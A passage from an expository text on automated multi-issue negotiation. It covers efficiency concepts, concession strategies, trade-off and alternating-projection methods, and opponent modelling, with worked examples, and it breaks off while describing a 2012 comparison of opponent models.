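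The best available procedure can still leave agents with dominated outcomes. Whether a procedure counts as efficient depends on when one judges it and which other procedures one compares it with. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (1981), the economists Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson distinguished three stages: ex ante, when nobody yet knows their own preferences; interim, when each agent knows only its own; and ex post, when all the preferences are known.

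A rule for reaching deals is efficient at a given stage if no other rule is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. At the interim stage, "everybody" includes each agent under every set of preferences it might have. So a rule that helps buyers with high values but hurts buyers with low values is not an improvement, even if it helps the average buyer. Researchers use the ex post kind of efficiency when they judge whether finished deals are Pareto optimal or measure their Pareto distance.

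Within any fixed set of rules, ex ante efficiency implies interim efficiency, which implies ex post efficiency. A rule that helped some versions of an agent and harmed none would also raise the average, so a rule that is best on average can't be improved in this way. But whether a rule is efficient can depend on which rules it is compared with. The Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium is ex ante efficient among the voluntary procedures that self-interested agents will follow without outside money, because none has higher expected gains. It is therefore also interim and ex post efficient among them. It is not ex post efficient among all conceivable rules, including those that agents would have reason to cheat on, because it leaves the seller at 0.4 and the buyer at 0.6 without a deal.

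Myerson and Satterthwaite point to earlier work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, who showed that truthful procedures can be efficient without a subsidy if agents can't back out after learning their own values. In the uniform case, for example, each agent could pay 1/12 to enter an efficient procedure. Before learning its value, each expects a net gain of 1/12, more than the 9/128 it would expect from the Chatterjee–Samuelson game. But a buyer who knows its value v expects v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative for values below about 0.41, so a buyer with such a low value would rather stay out. Two companies that commit to a procedure before they know what they will be negotiating about can therefore achieve more than two companies that already know their preferences when they meet.

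### From one object to a contract with several issues

The theorem applies fairly directly to price haggling. If the buyer and seller of a used car each keep their price limit private, and a worthwhile sale is possible but not certain, any voluntary way of bargaining will sometimes end without a sale even though a price acceptable to both exists.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the nine-offer contract, which has no money in it. Its proof adds up both agents' gains in money and compares them with the total, which doesn't exist when each agent's utility has its own arbitrary scale. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that two agents with private weights must sometimes end up with a dominated deal. Private preferences can still cause trouble without money, as they did in the declaration game. Money makes some problems easier, because an agent that gives way on one issue can be paid for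 it.

Even when agents can pay each other, their chances of reaching an efficient deal depend heavily on what happens if the negotiation fails. In the theorem the seller keeps the object, so a seller with a high value is hard to satisfy. Suppose instead that both agents want the object and that both get nothing unless they agree. Each agent must still be paid an average of 1/6 for its private knowledge, or 1/3 for the two together. But giving the object to whichever agent values it more now creates an average value of 2/3, which is enough to make an efficient procedure possible without a subsidy. Similarly, two agents who would both do badly without a contract may find an efficient deal easier to reach than the theorem suggests. The difficulty is greatest when either side has an alternative that could be as good as the deal.

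The theorem also assumes that an extra unit of money is always worth the same. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop this assumption and find that efficient trade is possible when utilities don't respond too strongly to the private information. In a later version, they add that enough risk aversion also makes it possible, and argue that realistic levels can be sufficient. This weakens the theorem as a prediction about people and small firms. It makes less difference to software agents that maximise expected profit for a large company, since their designers have more or less built the assumption in.

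Economists have moved only gradually from studying negotiations over one object to studying several. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two agents who negotiate over two assets and each have three private numbers, which they call a minimal departure from the classical setting. The electricity negotiation, with 48 private numbers per agent and no money, is much further from that setting.

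## How concession strategies end on dominated deals

Most negotiating agents do not declare their preferences or name prices for each issue. They ask for a lot at first and settle for less as time runs out. This concession strategy usually gets two agents to a deal, but it only controls how much utility each agent demands for itself and does not steer them towards the Pareto frontier.

### A falling target, an offer and an acceptance rule

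The standard agent has three parts. The first sets a target, the lowest utility the agent will currently settle for. The second picks an offer worth at least that much to the agent, and the third decides whether to accept the other side's offer.

The usual formula for the target goes back to 1998, when Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, described agents that could negotiate for different departments of British Telecom, for example over the time and quality of a network design. At time t, an agent with deadline T has given up a fraction

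α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)·(t/T)^(1/β)

of the distance between its best value and the worst value it would accept. The constant κ sets how much it gives up in its opening offer, and β sets the shape of the curve. With κ = 0 and a reservation value of 0, the target is 1 − (t/T)^(1/β):

| | 10% of time gone | 50% gone | 90% gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| β = 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
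| β = 10 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Faratin and colleagues call agents that concede slowly (β < 1) "Boulware" and agents that concede quickly (β > 1) "Conceder". Code published by Delft University of Technology uses the same curve, with a special case at β = 0 for a hardliner that never lowers its target.

The 1998 agents could also respond to factors other than time. Some conceded faster when they had few alternative partners, and others imitated the other side's recent concessions. An agent could combine these tactics and change the mix, for instance by moving gradually from Boulware to Conceder as the deadline approached.

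An agent accepts an offer if it values that offer more than the one it is about to make. Many later agents accept any offer that reaches their target, which is the rule used below. An agent may therefore accept an offer it rejected earlier, only because time has passed.

Faratin and colleagues did not expect these agents to find optimal deals, because the agents keep their scoring functions private and "it is not possible to optimize an unknown function". Each agent looks for a deal that the other will accept and that is as good as possible for itself.

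### How the buyer and the seller reach middle/middle

Suppose the buyer and the seller of the nine-offer contract both have reservation values of 0 and concede at a steady pace (β = 1). Each has time to make three proposals, at the start, halfway and at the deadline. The buyer opens with early/long, and the seller rejects it and asks for late/short.

Halfway through, the buyer's target has fallen to 0.5. Five offers are worth at least that much to it: early/long, early/middle, early/short, middle/long and middle/middle. If the buyer concedes exactly as far as its target allows, it proposes middle/middle. The seller's target is also 0.5, so it accepts, and each side gets 0.5. But early/short was also one of the five, and it would have given each side 0.8.

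The 1998 agents would have reached the same deal by a different route, because they apply α to each issue separately. Halfway through, each side has given up half of the delivery issue and half of the warranty issue, which gives middle/middle.

This wastes value at every stage of the negotiation, not just halfway. Once the buyer has given up a fraction α of every issue, it scores 1 − α on each. Its weights add up to 1, so its utility is also 1 − α, whatever the weights are. The seller scores α on each issue, so its utility is α. The two utilities therefore always add up to 1, whereas early/short gives a total of 1.6. The agents move along the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) as though they were haggling over one price, and the difference in their weights has no effect.

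Conceding on every issue can do even more harm when both sides want the same thing. Faratin and colleagues repeat a story from the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa about a police union and a city hall that discovered during talks that both wanted the police commissioner fired. An agent that conceded on that issue would have made both sides worse off. The researchers avoid this in their 1998 model by assuming that the agents notice such issues and settle them beforehand.

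The buyer and the seller could have avoided middle/middle by conceding more slowly. If both targets had stopped at 0.8 on the way down, the buyer would have proposed early/short and the seller would have accepted it. Some later strategies build on this idea. It is easy to apply with nine possible offers, but much harder with hundreds of thousands, because an agent can't make them all.

### What makes dominated deals more likely

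An agent's choice among offers it likes equally well can make a large difference to the other agent. No two offers in the table are worth the same to the buyer, so to show this, let the delivery date and the warranty take any value between their extremes, and write d and w for the buyer's scores on them. The offers worth exactly 0.5 to the buyer are those with 0.8d + 0.2w = 0.5. At one end of this line, the warranty is as long as possible and d is 0.375, which gives the seller only 0.125. At the other end, the warranty is as short as possible and d is 0.625, which gives the seller 0.875.

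An agent that ignores this difference often chooses at random. *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020) describes a common baseline, the "zero intelligence" agent, which draws a random value for each issue until it finds an offer that it can accept. A random point on the buyer's line is worth 0.5 to the seller on average, no more than middle/middle. In the original table, a buyer with a target of 0.5 that picks at random among its five offers is as likely to propose middle/middle as early/short. The seller, with the same target, would reject the other three. If both keep drawing at random until one accepts, half of their deals will be dominated.

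Acceptance then ends the negotiation, which makes the mistake permanent. The seller that accepts middle/middle never learns that the buyer would have preferred early/short, and holding out for a better deal would have been risky.

Under this protocol, agents may also explore too little of the offer space, because any offer they make may become the deal, as Mohammad (2025) points out in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*. A buyer with a target of 0.8 might want to know whether the seller cares more about the warranty than the delivery date. It could learn something by proposing middle/short, but the seller would probably accept, leaving the buyer with 0.4. Letting the agent that made the offer veto the agreement at the last moment reduces the problem, but Mohammad knows of no rigorous proof that the veto eliminates it.

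Agents also waste many of their turns on repeated offers, which made up more than 75 per cent of all offers in evaluations that Mohammad cites. A repeated offer tests no new combination of issues, but it can help the agent that makes it, because an agent that uses up the available time is likely to get more concessions from the other side. Researchers have written hundreds of strategies for this protocol, and hardly any come with a guarantee about the deals they reach.

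A deadline leaves less time for the search, especially for stubborn agents. With β = 0.1 and the competition's three-minute limit, an agent's target stays above 0.8 for the first 153 seconds, then drops to 0.5 in about 15 seconds. Waiting until the last moment does little harm when only a price is at stake, because the seller can name its lowest price at the end and the buyer will accept if any deal is possible.

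When a negotiation covers several issues, agents can concede all the way to their reservation values and still miss a deal that both would accept. Suppose the buyer's reservation value is 0.6 and the seller's is 0.3. At the deadline, the buyer proposes the least it can accept, which is middle/long. The seller refuses because this is worth only 0.1 to it, and the negotiation fails, although early/short would have given both sides 0.8. *Multiagent Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Incomplete Information*, by Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues, illustrates the same problem with a diagram of three agents, each of which has conceded as far as it can without reaching an offer that the others would accept.

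Complex preferences make even an agent's own part of the search difficult. Lai, Li and Sycara (2008), in *A General Model for Pareto Optimal Multi-Attribute Negotiations*, point out that someone who walks into a car dealership rarely has an explicit utility function. When utilities aren't weighted sums, the rate at which an agent would trade one issue for another can change from offer to offer, so no fixed order of concessions is always right.

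### Conceding on the least important issue first

To avoid these losses, an agent needs a better rule for choosing among offers it values equally. In *Generating Pareto-Optimal Offers in Bilateral Automated Negotiation with One-Side Uncertain Importance Weights*, Jazayeriy, Azmi-Murad and colleagues (2012) formulate the task as maximising the other agent's utility while keeping one's own at the target.

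If both utilities are weighted sums and the agents want opposite things on every issue, an agent can avoid dominated deals by conceding first on the issue with the lowest ratio of its own weight to the other agent's. For the buyer, that issue is the warranty.

A buyer who doesn't know the seller's weights can only guess at this order. With n issues, there are n! possible orders of concession, and usually only one is right. There are 2 possible orders for the two-issue contract and 40,320 for a negotiation over eight issues.

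A simple heuristic is to ignore the other side's weights and concede first on the issue one values least. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared this rule with random choice in experiments where trained neural networks negotiated over three issues with an agent whose target utility fell over time. When that agent chose randomly among all offers at its target utility, many of its offers were off the Pareto frontier. When it conceded on its least valued issue first, the final deals had an average Pareto distance of 0.00.

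This result can't hold for every pair of agents, although the paper describes it as guaranteed. Suppose the buyer's weights are 0.6 on delivery and 0.4 on the warranty, and the seller's are 0.8 and 0.2. The buyer concedes on the warranty first and arrives at early/short, worth 0.6 to it and 0.2 to the seller. Middle/long would have been better for both, at 0.7 and 0.4. Both agents care most about delivery, but the seller's preference is stronger, and the buyer can't tell this from its own weights. The rule works best when the agents have opposite priorities, as in the original contract.

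### Trade-offs by similarity

An agent can also use the other side's last offer as a clue to what that side wants. In *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002) tried to improve their earlier agents, which could only concede. The new agent first looks for a trade-off, meaning a different offer that is worth as much to it as its last one. Among such offers, it picks the one most similar to the other side's last proposal, assuming that the other side will like something close to what it just asked for.

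The agent scores similarity on each issue from 0 to 1, then averages the scores, weighting each issue by its estimate of how much that issue matters to the other side. If it has no estimate, it weights the issues equally.

The agent starts from the other side's last proposal and moves towards its own target in equal steps, without examining every offer of equal value. At each step, it generates several random variations that are better for itself by the same amount, and keeps the one most similar to the other side's proposal. The average time this takes grows in proportion to the number of issues.

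In the paper's example, a car dealer has proposed a green car for £27,000 in ten weeks, and the customer has answered with a yellow car for £21,000 immediately. The dealer's offer is worth 0.558 to the dealer and the customer's is worth 0.19. The dealer generates three alternatives that are also worth 0.558 to it:

| Alternative | Similarity to the customer's proposal |
|---|---|
| yellow, £28,132, 5 weeks | 0.839 |
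| red, £26,568, 12 weeks | 0.828 |
| violet, £28,506, 7 weeks | 0.751 |

The dealer proposes the yellow car. The scores use the dealer's own weight of 0.8 on price, not an estimate of the customer's. With a weight of 0.9 on price and 0.05 on each other attribute, the red car would have scored 0.845 and the yellow one 0.830. So a customer who cares almost only about price gets an offer £1,132 higher than the dealer's last one, when the dealer could have lowered the price by £432 without being worse off.

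In the finer version of the contract, the similarity rule works well. If the seller's last proposal was late/short and the buyer's target is 0.5, the most similar offer on the buyer's line has the shortest warranty and d = 0.625. This is the Pareto-optimal end of the line, and it is worth 0.875 to the seller. The buyer finds it with equal weights, or with any other guess that puts the seller's weight on delivery below 0.8. If the guess is above 0.8, the buyer picks the opposite end, which is worth 0.125 to the seller. With equal weights, and starting from the seller's favourite offer, the rule is the same as conceding on one's own least important issue first.

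The other side gets the whole benefit of such a trade-off. The seller's utility rises from 0.5 at middle/middle to 0.875, while the buyer's stays at 0.5. A buyer does better if it looks for trade-offs before it lowers its target. At a target of 0.8, the same rule leads to early/short.

Faratin and colleagues tested the method on a negotiation over price, quality, time and penalty, in which one agent cared most about quality and the other about price. When an agent took a single step or generated only five variations per step, its new offer was usually no better for the other side than its previous one, and sometimes worse. With 40 steps and 100 variations per step, the new offer was clearly better for the other side, and increasing the variations to 200 helped little more.

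The experiments also varied what the agent knew about the other side's weights. Knowing only how the other side ranked the issues worked about as well as knowing the exact weights. Randomly chosen weights gave significantly poorer results than equal ones, so an agent without good information should assume that all issues matter equally to the other side.

In further experiments, the agents negotiated until they reached a deal, with a deadline of twenty offers. A "smart" agent made trade-offs as long as the two sides' offers kept getting closer, and lowered its target by 0.05 when they stopped. A "responsive" agent only conceded. Others alternated between trading off and conceding, or chose between the two at random. Two smart agents reached the highest total utility but took 19 rounds. A smart agent paired with an alternating one reached a total of 1.27 in 14 rounds, and two random agents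 reached 0.99.

If the agents wanted opposite things on all four issues, the highest total possible under their weights would be 1.6, and splitting the difference on every issue would give 1.0. On that assumption, the random pair did no better than splitting the difference, while the pair with a total of 1.27 captured a little under half of the possible gain over it. Faratin and colleagues describe their results as first approximations from single cases, so small differences between pairs may mean little.

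The search assumes that the agent's own utility is a weighted sum, and it needs at least one continuous issue, such as price, to reach the target exactly. It would fail on the nine-offer table, where no two offers are worth the same to the buyer. Similarity is also hard to define for an issue like colour. Faratin and colleagues score colours by warmth, luminosity and visibility, which makes yellow very similar to red (0.83) and very different from violet (0.27). So a customer who likes yellow and violet but dislikes red would get the wrong car.

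### Alternating projection

Measuring similarity requires a guess at the other side's weights, which other researchers avoid by measuring plain distance between offers. Lai, Sycara and Li (2008), in *A Decentralized Model for Automated Multi-attribute Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, let an agent make several offers per turn. Among the offers that are worth its target, the agent chooses the one nearest to the best of the other side's previous offers, then adds a few random ones from the neighbourhood. The other side can accept the best of these or use it as the starting point for its reply. In their experiments, agents with complex preferences reached deals close to the Pareto frontier without a mediator. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) later used the same protocol with similarity as its measure of closeness.

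With one offer per turn, the method is called alternating projection, because projecting onto a set means finding its nearest point. Suppose the buyer and the seller both hold their targets at 0.8 in the finer version of the contract, and the seller has just proposed late/short. The buyer proposes the nearest offer worth 0.8 to itself, which gives the seller 0.62. The seller replies with the nearest offer worth 0.8 to itself, which gives the buyer 0.72. The buyer's next two proposals are worth 0.76 and 0.79 to the seller, so the seller now has to concede only 0.01 to close the deal. The agents have almost reached early/short without estimating each other's weights.

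This works because early/short is the only offer worth at least 0.8 to both. As long as the two sets of acceptable offers don't overlap, each agent's nearest-point replies move the proposals towards where the sets are closest. If the agents then lower their targets only until the sets touch, the offer at the point of contact is Pareto optimal, since any offer better for both would already have been in both sets.

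Agents that concede faster lose this benefit. If both targets drop to 0.5 immediately after the seller proposes late/short, the buyer's nearest offer is worth 0.5 to itself and 0.76 to the seller. The seller accepts. Early/short dominates this deal, though the deal is still better than middle/middle.

Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Bilateral Multiple-issue Negotiation with No Information about the Opponent*, proved that two agents using alternating projection can always reach an agreement. Their paper on more than two agents extends the proof by having each agent project the average of everyone's latest offers. It makes the following assumptions:

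1. Every issue is continuous.
2. Each agent's utility function is concave, which means that a blend of two offers is worth at least as much as the same blend of their utilities. The set of offers that an agent accepts then has no dents or gaps.
3. A whole region of offers, and not just a single point, is acceptable to everyone.
4. Every agent is willing to concede all the way to its reservation value.

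The proof shows that the total squared distance between the agents' latest offers and the average of those offers never increases, and that it shrinks to zero if a region of agreement exists. If all the agents reach their reservation values in finite time, they also reach a deal in finite time. Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Multilateral Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Private Information*, confirm that convergence doesn't depend on the concession strategy, so the agents may concede at any speed.

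The theorem guarantees only that everyone gets at least their reservation value. The deal may not be Pareto optimal, as the one at 0.5 and 0.76 shows.

Zheng and colleagues measured the quality of the deals in simulations with randomly generated concave utility functions. They compared the product of the agents' utilities with the product at the Nash bargaining solution. Over 100 runs, two agents reached 0.93 of the Nash product on average, in about 72 rounds. Groups of three to nine agents reached between 0.88 and 0.90, in 86 to 97 rounds.

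A ratio of 0.93 is fairly close to the Nash solution. If both agents lost equally, each would get about 4 per cent less utility than at that solution. But the ratio doesn't show how many of the deals were dominated. In the contract example, early/middle is Pareto optimal but reaches only 0.56 of the Nash product because it favours the buyer. Zheng and colleagues chose this measure because they knew of no efficient way to compute the frontier with many agents and issues.

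Distance is also a poor guide when the units are badly chosen. The calculations above measured both issues from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that the delivery scale is three times as long, as might happen if one issue is in days and another in months. With a target of 0.5, the buyer's nearest offer to late/short is now d = 0.4 and w = 0.9. This offer keeps most of the warranty and gives way on delivery, so the seller gets only 0.2, less than half of what it would get from middle/middle. The proof of convergence still holds, because stretching an axis creates no dents or gaps, and two agents that hold their targets at 0.8 will still end up near early/short. But agents that are in a hurry may do worse than if they had agreed on middle/middle.

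The method can break down if the sets of acceptable offers have dents or gaps, as they do when issues take only a few values. An agent may then find that the acceptable offer nearest the other side's proposal is the one it has just made. The two agents will repeat their offers until one lowers its target, even if an offer better for both lies a little further away.

An agent also needs a reason to keep conceding. Zheng and colleagues propose a reactive rule in which an agent compares the last two offers from each of the others, calculates how much better the later one is for itself, and lowers its target by the smallest of these improvements. If one agent stops conceding, the others soon do the same. In a simulation with five agents, one stopped halfway to its reservation value, and the negotiation ended without a deal although one was possible. Zheng and colleagues argue that this threat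 makes it rational to keep conceding. The averages reported above come from runs in which no agent was allowed to stop.

The threat gives an agent a reason not to stop conceding entirely, but it doesn't establish that conceding at the same pace as the others is its best choice. The rule also doesn't distinguish concessions from trade-offs. In the example with both targets at 0.8, the buyer's second proposal was 0.14 better for the seller than its first and no worse for the buyer. A seller following the reactive rule would respond by lowering its own target from 0.8 to 0.66. A buyer that knew this could keep its own target at 0.8 while the seller conceded.

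## Learning the other agent's preferences from its offers

An agent that follows a reactive concession rule is less likely to mistake a trade-off for a concession if it knows something about the other side's weights. In the last example, a seller that knew the buyer's weights would have seen no concession and kept its target at 0.8. A seller that guessed equal weights would have seen a concession of 0.07, half the 0.14 that the reactive rule rewards. In *Using opponent models for efficient negotiation* (2009), the agent learns the other side's preferences during the bidding and responds to its moves in a way close to tit for tat.

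Such an estimate of the other side's preferences or behaviour is called an opponent model. It also helps an agent choose among offers it likes about equally, a choice that concession strategies leave open. In *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) survey models from about 1997 to 2014 and point out that, despite the name, a good model can benefit both parties. They also note that software agents may exchange thousands of offers in less than a minute, which gives them far more to learn from than people, who may exchange as few as ten in a negotiation.

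An agent's offers are evidence of its preferences because an agent usually concedes first where it loses least. When the seller of the nine-offer contract moves from late/short to middle/short, it loses 0.1 in utility. It would have lost 0.4 by moving to late/middle. A buyer that sees the first move can guess that the seller cares more about the warranty than the delivery date. Most opponent models quantify this guess.

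### Weighing hypotheses against a pace of concession

The similarity rule for trade-offs works without learning, but Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, objected that it treats knowledge about similarity as public and does not account for the other side's private priorities. They proposed learning both the weights of the issues and the scores of the values. According to the paper's extended abstract, the method uses structural features of preferences and principles of rational behaviour to focus on the most likely utility functions.

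The agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which is a possible utility function v_h for the other side, and gives each a probability P(h). It also needs an assumption about how much utility the other side demands at each round, such as a steady fall from 1:

v*(t) = 1 − c·t

After the offer o at round t, the agent checks how far each hypothesis puts the offer from that expected level. A usual choice is a bell curve of width σ:

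P(o | h) ∝ exp( −(v_h(o) − v*(t))² / 2σ² )

The agent then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis about the other side's preferences. It multiplies each old probability by the likelihood of the observed offer under that hypothesis, then divides by the sum of these products so that the new probabilities add up to 1. It estimates any offer's value to the other side by averaging the offer's value under each hypothesis, weighted by the new probabilities.

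Suppose the buyer knows that the seller prefers late delivery and a short warranty, but not how much each matters. It considers three pairs of weights, equally likely at first, and assumes that the seller gives up 0.1 per round, with σ = 0.1. The seller's opening offer, late/short, is worth 1 under every hypothesis, so the buyer learns nothing from it about the weights. The seller then offers middle/short, and the buyer expects that offer to be worth 0.9 to the seller:

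| Seller's weights (delivery, warranty) | Value of middle/short to the seller | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.90 | 33% | 75% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 33% | 24% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.60 | 33% | 1% |

The buyer's average estimate of the weight on the warranty is now 0.72, not far from the true 0.8, after a single informative offer.

These probabilities depend heavily on the assumed pace of concession. If the buyer had expected the seller to give up 0.4 in that round, the last column would have been reversed, with 75 per cent on a seller that cares mostly about delivery. The buyer can't tell from the offers alone whether the seller is conceding slowly and cares about the warranty, or conceding quickly and cares about the delivery date.

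Repeated offers can also mislead the buyer. If the seller makes the same offer, middle/short, twice more while the buyer expects its demands to fall to 0.8 and then 0.7, the probability of equal weights rises to 75 per cent and that of the true weights drops to 24 per cent, because the buyer mistakes stubbornness for evidence about the seller's preferences.

The number of hypotheses also grows fast. With eight issues and ten possible weights for each, there are 100 million combinations, even before considering scores for the values. A scalable version of the Bayesian model therefore learns about each issue separately, leaving 80 weight hypotheses. *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2012) leaves out the original version because its designers did not intend it for more than 1,000 possible offers. The comparison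 does include a Bayesian model from the agent IAMhaggler, which saves time by updating only on offers it hasn't seen before.

### Counting what stays the same

Frequency models do without hypotheses and without an assumed pace. An issue that the other side rarely changes is taken as important to it, and a value that it offers often as one that it likes. A simple version, close to that of the competition agent HardHeaded, starts with equal weights and does the following after each new offer:

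1. For every issue with the same value as in the previous offer, add a small amount ε to the weight.
2. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Score each value by how often the other side has offered it, divided by the count for the value it has offered most often on that issue.

The estimated utility is then the usual weighted sum, v̂(o) = ŵ₁·ê₁(o₁) + … + ŵₙ·êₙ(oₙ), where the hats mark estimates.

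In the contract example, the seller offers late/short and then middle/short. The delivery date has changed and the warranty hasn't. With ε = 0.2, the warranty's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and delivery's stays at 0.5, which after division gives 0.58 and 0.42. The seller has offered late and middle once each, so both score 1, and early scores 0. On the warranty, short scores 1 and the other two values 0. Suppose the buyer's target is 0.5, the level at which the two sides settled on middle/middle earlier. It has five offers to choose from:

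| Offer | Value to buyer | Buyer's estimate for the seller | True value to seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| early/long | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| early/middle | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.4 |
| early/short | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.8 |
| middle/long | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.1 |
| middle/middle | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.5 |

The buyer proposes early/short, and the seller accepts as soon as its target is 0.8 or lower. Both end up with 0.8, compared with 0.5 under plain concession.

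The model describes the seller poorly. It doesn't distinguish a long warranty from a middle one, it rates late and middle delivery as equally good, and it puts far too little weight on the warranty. These errors don't affect the buyer's choice. The buyer's estimate of the seller's utility equals the warranty's weight for early/short and delivery's weight for middle/middle, so the buyer only has to get the order of the two weights right to prefer early/short. For this reason, researchers judge models in two ways that need not agree. They can compare the estimated utilities with the true ones, or give the model to an agent and look at the deals. Baarslag and colleagues did the latter.

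Frequency models differ mainly in how they estimate the weights. The N.A.S.H. agent's model assumes that the other side's first offer contains its favourite value on every issue, and counts how many of its offers include each favourite. The seller has included short in both of its offers and late in one, which gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The Smith agent's model bases each weight on the share of offers that contain the issue's most frequent value, and would give the same answer here. Agent X uses a more complex variant of HardHeaded's rule that also allows for an opponent's tendency to repeat offers.

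### How the other agent can defeat the inference

All these models infer preferences from behaviour, so they go wrong when the other agent doesn't behave as they assume. The Bayesian assumption about the pace of concessions never holds exactly, because no real opponent follows the assumed curve. The N.A.S.H. agent's assumption about the opening offer is more reliable. In the 2012 comparison, it held for every opponent except IAMcrazyHaggler, which picks its first offer at random.

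Whether an agent that keeps changing its offer on an issue cares little about that issue depends on how it scores the possible values. Suppose a seller puts a weight of 0.8 on delivery, is equally happy with late and middle, and hates early. It therefore alternates between offering late/short and middle/short. The buyer concludes that delivery hardly matters to the seller and proposes early/short, which is worth only 0.2 to the seller.

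The frequency method can still work when the other agent bids at random. Suppose the original seller draws at random from the five offers worth at least 0.5 to it. Three of them have a short warranty and two a middle one, so two successive offers agree on the warranty 52 per cent of the time. They agree on delivery only 36 per cent of the time, because the delivery dates are more spread out. The buyer would still conclude that the warranty matters more to the seller. Baarslag and colleagues make a related point about the agent IAMcrazyHaggler. A frequency model correctly treats its offers as about equally good for it, while a Bayesian model assumes a steady concession that isn't there and gets worse as the offers accumulate.

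A seller might also deliberately mislead the buyer. It can offer late/middle with little risk, because that offer is worth only 0.1 to the buyer, who is unlikely to accept it. After late/short and late/middle, the frequency method puts the larger weight on delivery. But if the buyer uses the model only to choose among offers that reach its own target, the bluff hurts the seller. At a target of 0.5, the buyer estimates that early/middle, early/short and middle/middle are each worth 0.42 to the seller. It would pick the one it likes best, early/middle, and the seller would get 0.4 instead of 0.8. Whatever the buyer's target, the seller does best when the buyer ranks the offers as the seller does, because the buyer is trying to pick the seller's favourite.

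Deception benefits the seller when the buyer's model of the seller also influences how much the buyer demands. Some agents set their target by using their model to estimate the Nash bargaining solution. If a bluff convinced the buyer that the seller's weights were 0.7 on delivery and 0.3 on the warranty, the estimated Nash solution would move from early/short to middle/short, which is worth 0.4 to the buyer and 0.9 to the seller. The seller's lie in the declaration game has the same result, but here the seller misleads the buyer through its offers. A designer concerned about this can use the model only to choose among offers, not to set the target.

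### Revealing a few weights and guessing the rest

An agent could also disclose some of its preferences to the other agent. The car negotiation system described earlier works this way. *Automated Multi-Attribute Negotiation with Efficient Use of Incomplete Preference Information* (Jonker and Robu, 2004) describes how its agents combine disclosed weights with guesses.

In their example, buyer and seller negotiate over a tow hedge, air conditioning, extra speakers, a CD player and the price. The buyer discloses its weight on the tow hedge, 0.176. The calculation also treats its weight on price, 0.588, as known, which leaves 0.235 to divide among the other three accessories. The seller looks at the buyer's first two bids and counts how many steps each accessory has dropped on a scale of good, fairly good, standard, meagre and none. A drop of zero, one, two, three or four steps earns a coefficient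 R of 6, 4, 3, 1 or 0.5. An accessory without a reliable trend gets 2. The estimated weight is

Wⱼ = (Rⱼ / sum of all R) × remaining weight

The buyer dropped air conditioning by two steps and the speakers and CD player by three each, so their coefficients are 3, 1 and 1. The seller's estimates are 0.141 for air conditioning and 0.047 for each of the others, compared with true values of 0.176 and 0.029. Like the frequency method, this method treats what the buyer gives up slowly as important to the buyer, but it also takes the size of the drop into account.

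The seller then concedes unequally across the accessories. For each, it computes

δ = (W_other − W_own) / (W_other + W_own)

which is positive if the buyer cares more. It moves a fraction τ(1 + δ) of the way from its own planned score towards the score of the buyer's last bid, where τ is its general willingness to concede. With τ = 0.3, an accessory of equal weight to both would get a fraction of 0.3. The tow hedge, where δ is 0.714, gets 0.514, and the speakers, on the estimated weights, get about 0.13. The seller accordingly went from no tow hedge to a fairly good one in a single round and never offered any speakers. It accepted a price of 18,083 in the fifth round, in a deal worth 0.907 to the buyer and 0.888 to itself.

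Jonker and Robu ran 96 negotiations with different weights and different amounts of disclosure. Disclosure or guessing improved the outcome by around 10 per cent when the agents had opposite priorities, by 3 to 4 per cent when their priorities were partly opposite, and not at all when they were identical. The algebra of trading across issues predicts the last result, because agents with the same weights have nothing to trade. In one set of negotiations that they plot, guessing helped little when the agents disclosed nothing. It brought the deal very close to the Pareto frontier when they disclosed one or two weights, and when they disclosed three, the deal was on the frontier without any guessing. The agents kept their value scores private throughout.

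Two features of the set-up make the guessing look better than it is. The seller can assume that every buyer prefers better accessories to worse ones, which solves half of the learning problem. Jonker and Robu also say they tuned the coefficients over many test runs in this one domain, so other domains may need different ones.

Jonker and Robu also tried to discourage cheating by scaling each agent's declared weights to add up to 1. An agent that exaggerates one issue then has to play down the others, so it cannot claim that everything matters enormously. It can still tell the kind of lie that worked in the declaration game, where the buyer's false weights of 0.3 and 0.7 also added up to 1. Jonker and Robu do not prove that honesty is an agent's best strategy, but in tests with 74 students they had found no obvious way for people to exploit the system in a single negotiation.

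### 17,920 matches with and without a model

By 2012 it was unclear whether modelling the other agent's preferences improved results, since agents that did no modelling had beaten agents that did, and had even won the annual competition. An inaccurate model can hurt an agent by leading it to keep proposing offers that the other side dislikes. A slow model can also hurt, because under a three-minute limit an agent makes fewer offers if it spends time updating its model. Baarslag and colleagues call this the time/exploration trade-off.

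To measure the effect of the model alone, they took the models out of competition agents and put each one into the same simple agent. This agent lowered its target over time, gathered offers worth about that much to itself, and proposed the one that the model rated best for the other side. It had four versions, ranging from a slow conceder (β = 0.1 in the earlier notation) to a fast one (β = 2). They tested the agent with six learned models, with a "perfect" model that was the opponent's true utility function, and with no model.

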